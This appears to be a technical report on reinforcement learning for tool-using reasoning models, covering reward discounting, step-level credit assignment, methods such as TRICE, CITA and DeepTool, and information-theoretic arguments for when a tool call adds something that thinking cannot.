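Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is the same whether the steps are tokens or turns. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places the reward for a turn on the token that ends it and gives every other token zero. If the final turn's reward is 1, the rewards from any token in that turn onward add up to 1, which is also the return for the whole turn.

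With γ below 1, the definitions come apart. Consider a discount of 0.99 per step and one of 0.9999 per token, which looks much gentler:

| Attempt | Share of the final reward left, γ = 0.99 per step | Share of the final reward left, γ = 0.9999 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps of 100 tokens | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 | 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82 |
| 20 steps of 1,000 tokens | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 | 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14 |
| 1 step of 20,000 tokens | 0.99 | 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14 |

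At 100 tokens per step, the two schemes agree. If the model thinks ten times as long before each action, the per-step discount stays the same, but under the per-token discount the start of the attempt gets about a seventh of the reward. A per-token factor of about 0.99999 would make the schemes agree again in the second row, but they would then no longer agree in the third. No single conversion works for every attempt, because the amount of thinking per action varies.

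A per-token discount therefore penalizes long reasoning, and a per-step discount penalizes long interactions. The training objective does distinguish between reasoning and interaction here, through a choice of discount that can look like a minor technical setting.

Moonshot AI trains its search agent, *Kimi Researcher*, with a per-step discount that applies only to correct trajectories and is meant to encourage shorter, more efficient exploration. If a correct trajectory has T steps and a final reward of r, step i receives r × γ^(T−i). If γ were 0.99, the first step of a 10-step success would receive 0.91 of the reward, and the first step of a 50-step success would receive 0.61. The model still trains on long series of searches, but its early steps receive more reward when it finishes sooner. *Let It Flow* similarly applies its discount per interaction chunk, so a long stretch of thinking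 within a chunk does not reduce the reward further.

### MiniMax's rewards for individual steps

One reward at the end gives little guidance when an attempt is very long. MiniMax reports trajectories of up to 192,000 tokens with thousands of intermediate actions. These two maxima probably don't describe the same trajectories, because two thousand actions in 192,000 tokens would average 96 tokens per action, including the thinking before it and the result after it, which would leave very little room for reasoning.

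MiniMax gives each step a reward with three parts:

rₜ = α × process reward + β × speed reward + performance reward

The performance reward reflects success at the task, and α and β weight the other two rewards. The process reward has separate rules for thinking and acting. It penalises mixing languages and making tool-call format errors, and it rewards well-structured reasoning between actions.

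The speed reward depends on how long an attempt takes compared with a reference time. MiniMax introduced it because two attempts can do equally good work at very different speeds, for instance if one runs its tools in parallel and the other runs them one by one. Elapsed time increases with both reasoning length and interaction length, but it also depends on whether calls run in parallel. Thinking for 20,000 tokens takes time even without any calls, and two searches issued together finish sooner than two in sequence, though the interaction length is the same. In effect, the speed reward combines both lengths into one measure, with weights that depend on how fast the model writes and how slowly its tools respond.

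MiniMax then calculates the advantage at each step from the rewards still to come:

advantage at step t = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) − baseline

Suppose a model makes a formatting error at step 2 of a four-step attempt, for a penalty of 0.2, and earns 1 for success at step 4. With a baseline of 0.5 and no speed reward, steps 1 and 2 each have an advantage of 0.3, and steps 3 and 4 each have 0.5. The penalty lowers the advantage of step 1 as well as step 2, because step 1 might have contributed to the error, but it doesn't affect steps 3 and 4, which came after the error. In plain GRPO, all four steps would have the same advantage.

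MiniMax treats each completion as one step, so the thinking and the tool call within a step receive the same advantage. The malformed call at step 2 therefore also lowers the advantage of any sensible reasoning just before it. MiniMax's formula for the advantage contains no discount. Its report also gives a version of the return with a discount factor γ, but no value for γ, so it is unclear how heavily M2's training favoured early success.

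MiniMax mixes reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks in each stage of training, and raises the maximum context length from stage to stage, separately for each domain. The model is therefore trained on long reasoning and long interaction during the same period. If it turned out to be unusually persistent, it would be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

Other developers also reward both behaviour and outcomes. Verma reports that a small search agent, whose reward had no behavioural component, spammed tool calls. A reward for correct answers alone may fail to discourage useless calls. Cheng and colleagues had the opposite worry and avoided rewarding calls, since doing so can also encourage useless ones.

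### Finding the steps that mattered

Under GRPO, a model that makes ten useless searches and one good one, and then answers correctly, gets the same positive advantage for all eleven. Over many attempts, the advantages for the useless searches should average out, since such searches appear in failures too, but this takes a lot of data when attempts are long. Working out which parts of an attempt caused its result is called the credit assignment problem.

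Tool calls are an obvious place to divide a trajectory. According to Wang and colleagues, the method ARPO restarts attempts just after a tool returns a result and gives the resulting advantage to everything that follows. Another, GIGPO, compares different actions the model took from the same history.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, present evidence that individual calls matter a great deal. In their tests, success fell sharply as tasks required more calls. When they rewound failed attempts by one step, the model still could not recover from 95% of them, and when they rewound four steps, it could not recover from 76%. The decisive mistake had often happened well before the attempt visibly failed. At 49% of the points where they could compare tools, the model preferred one with a lower success rate than an alternative.

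Errors could build up over a series of calls. If each call has a 95% chance of being correct and one mistake ruins the attempt, an attempt with 5 calls succeeds 77% of the time and one with 20 calls only 36% of the time. But tasks that need 20 calls are probably harder in other ways too, so the falling success rate doesn't prove that the calls themselves cause the failures. The recovery figures are better evidence for that, because they cover attempts that have already gone wrong.

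Li and colleagues respond with CITA, a method that scores possible calls before the agent makes one. It trains a separate model to estimate how likely a call is to lead to eventual success in a given context. The training data come from logged attempts, a simulator built from records of which tools tend to follow which, and another language model's judgements of how two options would turn out. At each step the agent proposes three calls, and CITA carries out the one with the highest product of estimated success probability and confidence.

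In one CITA example, a student asks an agent to find and complete unfinished quizzes on a course website. The agent must start a quiz attempt before it can list the questions. A model trained only on worked examples skips this step, and every later step fails. CITA scores starting the attempt at 0.61 and listing the questions at 0.20, so the agent starts the attempt. For the first model, an ordinary reward at the end would have shown only that the whole task had failed.

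Across three benchmarks and two models, CITA raised the success rate by an average of 9.93 percentage points over the strongest earlier method in each setting, to 49.7%. Part of this gain comes from choosing among candidate calls, since success fell to 42.8% when the agent proposed only one at a time. The scores are also part of the training reward, and removing them lowered success to 44.4%. The success measure is generous because GPT-4o judges the results and partly completed tasks count. The models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, are also small and not reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that can think for thousands of tokens before it chooses a tool.

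CITA's definition of a trajectory excludes thinking. The context it scores consists of the user's request, the earlier calls and their results. Wang and colleagues object to methods that divide trajectories only at tool calls, because the decisive point may occur during the reasoning.

Two examples come from a 1.7-billion-parameter model working on maths problems. In one, the model had to find all the values that an arithmetic expression could take with different placements of brackets. It listed only six placements in its thinking. Python evaluated the list correctly and returned two values, but the right answer was four. The call worked, and neither a different tool nor a better response to the result would have fixed the incomplete list. In another attempt, Python returned the same error twice, but the model answered correctly using algebra it had done before either call. The errors were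 the most noticeable events in the trajectory, but they didn't affect the outcome.

Their own method, Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization, looks for decisive points anywhere in the model's writing:

1. The model makes six complete attempts at a problem.
2. The software checks every 64 tokens for places where the model was unusually uncertain about what to write next.
3. It restarts from some of those places, keeping the earlier text fixed, for up to ten more attempts.
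4. It measures how much the rewards vary among attempts that share the same opening.

If four continuations from one point earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible when each reward is 0 or 1, so what the model writes next evidently affects whether it succeeds. If all four succeed, the standard deviation is 0, and the model was probably uncertain only about wording. The method gives larger advantages to text that follows points where the rewards vary.

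With the same number of attempts per problem, the method beat ARPO in maths by an average of 1.7 percentage points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points with a 4-billion-parameter model. On search tasks it led by 1.8 points with both models. The gains are consistent, but looking inside the thinking may not have caused them, because the two methods also differ in how they share out attempts and assign credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run the controlled test, which would use a version of their method that restarts only at tool calls.

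The test of the adjusted advantages is weaker than it looks. Removing the adjustment lowered the maths average by about 3 points for both models, even though the adjustment can change an advantage by at most 10% with the settings used. Most of the drop comes from two 30-question competition exams, on which each model got four fewer questions right in total, a difference that could easily be chance.

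The bracket example still shows a gap in methods that divide an attempt by its tool calls. However finely they score the calls, they treat all the thinking between two calls as a single block. When an agent writes only 35 tokens before each action, little can go wrong in each block. But a reasoning model might write 5,000 tokens before a call and make several decisions in them that determine the outcome.

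## Teaching a reasoning model to use tools while it thinks

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in a model's attempts. If no attempt contains a tool call, training can't reinforce tool use, even when a tool would have helped. Some strong reasoning models make almost no tool calls when this training begins.

Cheng and colleagues gave a Python tool to three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models: two reasoning models, labelled "thinking", and an ordinary chat model, labelled "instruct". Each model made 400 attempts with the tool on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition maths problems.

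| Model | Accuracy without Python | Accuracy with Python | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

The thinking models wrote more than 15,000 tokens per attempt and ran almost no code, yet their accuracy fell when the tool was available. They made too few calls for bad ones to explain the drop, so the cause must be the changed prompt. The instruct model lost 11.8 points, more than either thinking model, which undercuts Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that thinking models are fragile in a way that instruct models are not. The 4-point drop in the smallest model could also be partly chance.

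Larger models can behave similarly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of inefficient tool use, gives an example in which the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model runs Python to confirm its own reasoning rather than to solve the problem. Thinking can also make tool selection worse. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested three Qwen models on finding the right tools in a large collection, and all three did worse overall with thinking switched on. Qwen3.6-27B's score fell the most, from 0.461 to 0.268 on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of the three models was trained for that task.

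### A necklace problem

One BeyondAIME problem is to count the necklaces of 16 red and blue beads that have no three consecutive beads of the same colour. Necklaces that differ only by a rotation or a flip count as one. The standard method is Burnside's lemma. A ring of 16 beads has 32 symmetries (16 rotations and 16 reflections). For each symmetry, one counts the valid colourings it leaves unchanged, and the answer is the average of the 32 counts.

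Qwen3-30B-Thinking did all this in text and reached a total of 2,420, which gives 2,420 / 32 = 75.625. The number of necklaces has to be whole, so something was wrong. The model called Python only after this, and its program contained the same mistaken assumptions. The program also rounded down, which hid the error, and the model answered 75.

TRICE-30B, which Cheng and colleagues trained from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, used the same method but did the counting in Python. Its first call counted the valid colourings of rings of several sizes, and the model used these counts to work out that the rotations contribute 2,272. Its second call found 42 unchanged colourings for each of the 8 reflections through beads and 26 for each of the 8 through gaps, which makes 544. This gives (2,272 + 544) / 32 = 88, which is correct. The model then listed all 2,206 valid colourings, grouped those that match after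 rotating or flipping, and got 88 groups.

The untrained model made one call, which could only return the consequences of assumptions the model had already made. TRICE-30B's calls returned counts it did not yet have, early enough for it to use them in the rest of its reasoning.

### Why rewarding correct answers may not be enough

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASTER*, started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a reward only for correct answers. The model gradually came to use tools very little. When they required a tool call as well as a correct answer, calls increased at first, but the model often fell back to shallow checks of what it had already worked out. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about images. An extra reward for tool use led to more calls, but the model often wrote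 its answer before using the tools.

The advantage formula helps explain why a model can stop calling tools during training. Suppose two of a group of eight attempts use a tool and fail, while three of the other six succeed. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each attempt that used a tool gets an advantage of about −0.77. Training then makes those calls less likely, even if a better-written call would have solved the problem. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

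Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, measured how often every tool-using attempt at a question fails in models that reason about images. The models used a tool in 20% to 35% of attempts. Among questions where at least one attempt used a tool, the attempts with tools all failed on about 40%, while the attempts without tools all failed on about 25%. Part of that gap arises because fewer attempts used tools, and two or three attempts are more likely to all fail than five or six, but the damage to training is the same whatever the cause.

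One remedy is to keep the thinking from a failed attempt and try new tool calls after it. Across 16 continuations from the same thinking, the calls fell into about three meaningfully different kinds on average, so the thinking evidently did not determine which calls the model would make. At 8 billion parameters, the method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.8 points.

Tool use can nearly disappear during training, even after a model has learned it. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports on training a visual agent that could already use its tool. The agent's accuracy on spatial questions rose to 59.2% while the share of attempts with a tool call fell from about 20% to 2%. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models learn to call tools by default, even for questions they could answer without them. Whether tool use rises or falls probably depends on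 whether attempts with or without tool calls succeed more often early in training.

### Learning from a teacher

Cheng and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a student model learns to reproduce example trajectories token by token. A stronger model, the teacher, produced the examples. The researchers compared two candidate teachers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, which were about equally accurate but used Python differently. GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of problems, in snippets that averaged 137 tokens and built on the results of earlier calls. MiniMax-M2.7 ran code on 66.4% of problems, in programs that averaged 325 tokens and often repeated definitions it had already used.

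Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher. The student of GPT-OSS-120B made 29.3 tool calls per attempt but wrote only 37,200 tokens. The student of MiniMax-M2.7 made 1.2 calls, wrote 68,300 tokens and was less accurate. They suggest that a small model can write short snippets more reliably, and that a long program needs more planning in text before the model gets any feedback.

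Zhang and colleagues also found that examples with many calls worked best. From 45,000 trajectories, they selected the 4,000 with at least nine tool calls. After reinforcement learning, the model first trained on these 4,000 did better than one first trained on all 45,000, and it beat one first trained on 22,000 trajectories with at most one call by a wider margin. The amount of data can't explain this, because the best model started from the smallest set. But problems that take nine calls may also be harder, which could account for some of the benefit.

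By contrast, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* that fewer, more deliberate tool calls work better than frequent ones. Their reward included a small bonus for each call, up to a limit, which may have encouraged calls that added little. The number of calls is probably a poor measure of how well a model uses tools unless each call returns information the model can use.

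How the training examples were made also matters. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the ReTool examples, in which code replaces passages of reasoning that a model had originally written as text, and it scored 3.7% on the AIME 2025 competition. The same model scored 29.8% after training on trajectories in which the teacher actually used the tool from start to finish. These trajectories show why the teacher called the tool, how it checked the result and what it did after an error.

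Cheng and colleagues also kept only the problems on which Python clearly helped the teacher, which tried each one several times with Python and several times without. The student trained on these problems scored 75.0% with Python on HMMT 2025, another maths competition, compared with 69.6% when the problems were chosen at random. On BeyondAIME the gain was only 1.2 points.

### Losing the ability to reason without tools

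Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Thinking only on examples with tools badly damaged its reasoning in text. Without Python, its accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its attempts ran out of tokens. If all of those count as wrong, the attempts that finished were right about 61% of the time. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from attempts that never reached an answer, but this doesn't show that the reasoning was intact, because attempts at easier problems are more likely to finish.

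In one such attempt, the model had to find the smallest positive number that is not a sum of exactly 7,263 powers of two, each with a plus or minus sign. It tried a smaller case with four powers and wrote a Python program to test the numbers up to 31. It couldn't run the program, so it made up the output, which wrongly showed 31 as impossible (31 = 16 + 8 + 8 − 1). The model treated this result as evidence, invented another for five powers, and based a false general rule on the two. It later wrote nearly the same line of code more than 1,500 times, until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens.

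The model had learned a pattern of code followed by a result, and it continued the pattern when nothing could supply the result. An attempt like this has an interaction length of zero, even though it may look like an interaction.

Adding text-only examples to the training data raised accuracy without Python to 49.0%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss, and cut the share of attempts that ran out of tokens to 19%. Accuracy with Python hardly changed on BeyondAIME and rose to 78.3% on HMMT. Removing examples longer than 16,000 tokens then raised the HMMT score to 82.5%, perhaps because the student had been imitating the length of the teacher's responses as well as their method.

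### Form, substance and noise

Cheng and colleagues tested the 30B model repeatedly during fine-tuning and describe three stages. In the first, "form", the model quickly learns to make tool calls, but its accuracy falls and more attempts run out of tokens. In one early attempt, it had to count the regions into which ten planes divide space. It called a function, received an error, imported the function's library again and repeated the same call, continuing this way for more than 80 consecutive tool calls. Interaction length includes all these calls, although the later errors gave the model no new information.

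In the second stage, "substance", the number of calls stops rising and their results start to help. Accuracy rises, both for single attempts and for the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. In the third stage, "noise", the model has little left to learn from the examples except incidental features of the teacher's responses, such as their length. Performance then levels off or declines.

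### Keeping reinforcement learning stable

For the reinforcement learning that followed, Cheng and colleagues assembled 4,325 difficult problems, each in a version with Python and a version without. They tried starting the 30B model's training from three checkpoints, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the fine-tuning examples. Training from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints eventually collapsed.

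The model with one pass already called tools often but used them badly, and reinforcement learning amplified its mistakes. The failure after 16 passes is more surprising, because that model was more accurate on single attempts than the model with 8 passes.

The explanation is that one program generates the attempts and another calculates the changes to the model, and small numerical differences lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. A difference of 0.001 hardly matters for a token with a probability of 0.9, but it doubles a probability of 0.001. The mismatch was about five times as large after 16 passes as after 8, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the teacher. They add that tool results insert text the model would not have written into the context, making the model more likely to produce very improbable tokens. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated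 Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that such shifts accumulate as tool use becomes more frequent and raise the risk of collapse. Extra calls can therefore make training less stable in a way that extra thinking does not.

Off-policy updates, which train a model on attempts made by an earlier version of it, caused another collapse. Cheng and colleagues had divided each batch of attempts into four parts and updated the model after each part, so the last three updates were off-policy. Making only one update per batch largely solved the problem.

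The 30B model needed another safeguard because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the generating program and the training program could send the same token through different ones. A technique called rollout routing replay records which sub-networks each token used during generation and reuses them during training. This made training more stable and improved the final score.

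### What the training achieved

The results for the 4B model show how much each part of the recipe contributed. The two fine-tuned versions come from separate training runs.

| Version of the 4B model | HMMT 2025 without Python | HMMT 2025 with Python | BeyondAIME without Python | BeyondAIME with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.8% | 58.3% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuned on tool examples only | – | 75.0% | 34.1% | 53.5% |
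| Fine-tuned on mixed examples | – | 78.3% | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| Final model, TRICE-4B | 71.3% | 86.7% | 58.5% | 71.3% |

On BeyondAIME, the fine-tuned versions with Python still did slightly worse than the original model without it. Most of the improvement came with reinforcement learning. By the end, using Python raised the 4B model's score on this benchmark by 12.8 points, after lowering it by 4 points at the start. For the 30B model, the effect of using Python went from an 8-point loss to an 11.5-point gain, and TRICE-30B scored 82.5% with Python.

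On AIME 2025, the final models scored 96.7% and 99.2% with Python. Reasoning without tools also improved on most benchmarks, though TRICE-4B's score on AIME 2025 without Python fell from 82.5% to 79.2% after training. The benefits extended beyond maths, the only subject in the training data. On FrontierScience, a test of scientific problem-solving, the 4B model's score rose from 27.5% to 42.0%.

### Rewarding each step in DeepTool

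*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) supervised individual tool calls instead of whole attempts. It started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, which are not reasoning models, so the method had to teach both thinking and tool use.

To create examples, one model with access to a reference solution planned each step, and a second model wrote the thinking and the code. The software sometimes broke the code on purpose or returned a false error, so that some examples would show recovery from errors. In one example, a misspelled "import" causes a syntax error, which the second model finds and corrects in its next piece of thinking.

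After fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, He and colleagues split further trajectories into separate steps for reinforcement learning. At each step, the model receives the correct history up to that point and writes its thinking and its next action. If the format is valid, the reward is

similarity = 2 × matching characters / (length of the model's action + length of the reference action)

The thinking isn't scored, so the model can reason in any way that leads to a similar action. But scoring actions by text similarity can rank wrong code above correct code. If the reference is `print(6*7)`, the equally correct `print(7*6)` scores 0.8, while the incorrect `print(6*8)` scores 0.9.

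Each step in this stage starts from a correct history, so the model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. The history includes earlier tool results, but the episode ends before the model sees the result of its own call. The training horizon is therefore one step, even though the finished model makes several calls in a row.

| Qwen2.5-7B on | Original model | Fine-tuned without thinking | Fine-tuned with thinking | After reinforcement learning |
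|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.2% | 15.0% | 38.3% | 40.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 20.4% | 28.6% |
| MATH500 | 51.9% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 84.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 21.7% | 45.6% | 68.1% | 64.0% |

Thinking between calls made a large difference, especially on AIME 2024. He et al. describe the improvement from stage to stage as steady, but after reinforcement learning the AMC score fell and Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 dropped from 35.0% to 30.0%. TRICE-4B scored far higher on AIME 2025, at 96.7%, but it started from a model that already scored 82.5% without tools, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two kinds of reward.

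### Separate skills in small models

The Qwen3 thinking models could write 15,000 tokens of good mathematics without running any code, but they needed training to combine long reasoning with tool use. Learning to use tools impaired their ability to reason in text, and training on text-only examples restored much of that ability.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the two lengths have different effects in training. They trained two copies of a model with the same 18,000-token text limit, but allowed one up to 10 tool calls per attempt and the other up to 50. In tests that allowed up to 256 calls, the copy trained with the 50-call limit scored 83.0% and the other 77.7%. When the tests allowed only 2 calls, the copy trained with the 50-call limit scored 32.3% and the other 51.5%.

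These results come from small open models, mostly working on maths with Python. A model can often solve such problems without Python by thinking instead, though it writes more text and makes more errors. It can't edit a file or look up today's news without a tool. Developers of frontier models also train with tools much earlier and on a far larger scale. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to call tools, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes models designed for agent work from the start. In such models, thinking and acting may develop together, without a later stage of training to combine them.

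Early training with tools doesn't guarantee that a model will use them in every subject. MiniMax-M2.7 still solved a third of the maths problems without running any code. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that could already combine reasoning with tools, improved from 76.0% to 81.0% on BeyondAIME with the recipe that Cheng and colleagues developed.

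## What a tool call adds that more thinking cannot

A maths problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. But if a user asks whether a flight is delayed this afternoon, the model could think for 50,000 tokens and still not know, because its training ended some time ago and the user's message doesn't mention a delay. It could find out with one call to a flight-status service.

The result of a tool call can give a model new information about the world, while more thinking draws only on the model's weights and the text it already has. This difference is the main argument against treating reasoning length and interaction length as a single quantity.

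### The argument in terms of information

Let Y be the correct answer and s the text the model has so far. H(Y | s) is the uncertainty about Y that remains given s, measured in bits. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, define the gain from an observation o as the conditional mutual information

I(Y; o | s) = H(Y | s) − H(Y | s, o)

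which is the uncertainty before the observation minus the average uncertainty after it. If the flight is as likely to be delayed as not, H(Y | s) is 1 bit. A status service that is always right removes all of it, for a gain of 1 bit. A service that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, for a gain of 0.53.

A thought a depends only on s, the model's weights θ and the random choice among likely next tokens. None of these changes when the flight is delayed. Given s and θ, the thought is therefore independent of Y:

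I(Y; a | s, θ) = 0

The weights belong in this formula because they hold facts from training that are not in s. Thinking can bring such a fact into the text, where later steps can use it, but the fact was already in the weights.

The zero is exact only for an ideal reasoner, which would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from s and θ. Real models are far from that. The question "what is 17 × 23?" determines its answer, yet a model may be unsure of the answer until it works through the multiplication. Kim and colleagues therefore measure the progress of thinking by the model's uncertainty, which can fall without any outside evidence.

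Their experiments show how much of its ability a model can leave unused. They took failed attempts at maths problems by two Qwen3 base models, cut each one off partway and inserted a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" This corrected around 15% of the failures, although the inserted words gave no hint of what had gone wrong. Restarting from the same points without those words corrected fewer, and almost none of the attempts that were already 90% complete.

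Models are poor at detecting their own mistakes by thinking alone. When four reasoning models began to doubt an earlier step without any visible error, the attempt was wrong only 24% of the time on average. A tool result that contradicts a model's reasoning gives it a more direct reason to recheck its work. Kim and colleagues suggest that such results could reduce a model's need to doubt itself, but they left tests on agents to future work.

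Mutual information is also an average over possible observations. The average can't be negative, but a single observation can mislead, as when the 90%-accurate service reports the wrong status. And mutual information measures the information available in a result, but a model may misread or ignore that result.

### Calculations, lookups and actions

Tool calls differ in what they add, and the information argument applies fully to only some of them.

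| Kind of call | Example | What it adds | Could more thinking replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Adding up 500 sales figures that are already in the prompt | A result that follows from what the model has | In principle, at a cost in tokens and reliability |
| Search or file read | Checking a flight's status | Information missing from the model's text and weights | No, although thinking may improve a guess |
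| Action on the world | Booking a taxi | A change outside the model | No, although thinking may improve the choice of action |

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, gives today's weather in Vienna as an example of information a model needs a tool to get. Without one, the model could reason from the season to a likely temperature range, but it couldn't find out whether it is raining. A search for something the model already knows adds much less, because at most it confirms what the model remembers.

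The formula misses most of the value of actions. A call to a taxi-booking service might return only a confirmation number, which gives the model almost no information, but the user now has a taxi. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook on agents, similarly distinguishes retrieval, which mainly adds to a model's knowledge, from tools that let the model manipulate its environment, for example by sending messages or controlling robots.

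Actions may also be irreversible. A model can discard drafts of a message while thinking, but it can't take back a message it has sent. Repeating an action can do harm that repeating a calculation doesn't, such as booking a second taxi. Thinking is therefore especially valuable before an action, even though it can't substitute for one.

Whether a call does a calculation, brings in information or changes the world depends more on the situation than on the tool. A model can use Python to multiply two numbers, read a spreadsheet or send an email. The software repair from the start of this report includes all three kinds of call among its 50. Listing a directory and opening a file bring in information, and editing a line changes the world. Running the program would be a pure calculation if the model had all the code and inputs, but in practice the run may also reveal something the model didn't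 know, such as which version of a library is installed.

Interaction length counts all these calls equally, including useless ones such as the repeated failing calls in the planes problem. A model with a high interaction length therefore had many chances to learn or change something, but it may have used few of them.

### When a calculation is worth a call

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give two arguments that a Python tool lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. One is a formal proof that uses a function that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. A model that can call the function gets the string, while a model that can't has to guess it and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

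The proof is sound, but it applies better to lookups than to calculations. The string is random, so nobody could work it out from the input, and the call supplies m bits of new information. Lin and Xu present the function as an idealised version of real ones such as SHA-256, which computers use to produce short fingerprints of files. But SHA-256 follows published steps, which a model could in principle carry out in text if it made no mistakes.

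The second argument, about token use, applies better to calculations. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. At ten tokens per number, checking them in text would take 100 million tokens, about 500 times the context window of MiniMax's M2. For any fixed token limit, some calculations are too long to write out but can be done by a program that fits within the limit.

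This argument compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, but with more thinking a model might find a different one. Adding the numbers from 1 to ten million one by one is impractical in text, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum in a line. So how far thinking can replace a calculation depends partly on whether the problem has a shortcut and whether the model can find it.

Lin and Xu tested their claims with Qwen3-8B on 512 very hard maths problems, allowing 256 attempts at each. The model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. Python helped even on the problems that another model had rated least suited to computation, where the gap was about 9 percentage points.

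Some of this gain may have come from training, because Lin and Xu had further trained the model that used Python and apparently compared it with the original Qwen3-8B. They also cut off every attempt at 16,384 tokens, so a text-only model with a higher limit might have solved some of the 79.

A second result from the same work suggests that extra calls aren't valuable in themselves. Lin and Xu changed the advantages in training to favour earlier use of code. On AIME 2025, the model's first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy did not change significantly. One would expect this if the additional calls mostly returned results the model could also have reached by thinking.

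In April 2025, OpenAI reported that, with Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 and o3 scored 98.4%. It warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, since a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a short program can often find it by trying the possibilities. TRICE-30B later did about as well, so the exam can no longer separate good tool users from very good ones.

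### Is there a limit to calculating in text?

Language models make mistakes in long calculations even when the calculations fit in the context window. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the design of today's models is part of the cause, and that beyond a certain number of steps a model needs a tool to be reliable.

Their main test is a puzzle in which the model must turn one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbours. For example, [3, 1, 4, 2, 5] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] in three swaps:

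1. Swap the first and second items to get [1, 3, 4, 2, 5].
2. Swap the third and fourth to get [1, 3, 2, 4, 5].
3. Swap the second and third to get [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always solves the puzzle, so the model needs no insight, but it must keep exact track of the list. In one failed attempt, the model chose a legal swap that should have turned [1, 3, 4, 2, 5] into [1, 4, 3, 2, 5], but wrote [1, 4, 2, 3, 5] and continued from the wrong list.

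Guo and colleagues tested twelve models on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps. The models solved between 17% and 42% of the puzzles without a tool, and between 76% and 94% with one.

The tool was a solver that returned the complete sequence of swaps. The model only had to call it correctly and copy the result, and the remaining failures were errors in those two steps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect solver gives an upper limit on the benefit of a tool. They found similarly large gaps on tasks adapted from software repair, web navigation and database queries, but agents doing such work rarely have a tool that returns the whole solution.

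The results are clearest as a description of how errors accumulate. In their model, the chance of an error at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, and γ/L is how much it grows with each step. Adding up the errors gives an upper bound on the chance of completing m steps without one:

P ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/2L)

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the model would complete 30 steps about 55% of the time. The growth term lowers this to about 35%, close to the 34% that Guo and colleagues observed. They fitted the values to the same data, so the match is not independent confirmation.

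The deterministic horizon is the number of steps at which accuracy falls to 50%. It was 22 for GPT-4o and ranged from 19 to 31 across the twelve models.

The claim that this limit is architectural rests on weaker evidence, which comes from fine-tuning one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 correct solutions. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on puzzles of up to 10 steps but by only 0.9 points on those with more than 20. This shows that a modest amount of training on correct solutions did little to help one small model with long puzzles. It doesn't rule out larger gains from more data, a bigger model or reinforcement learning.

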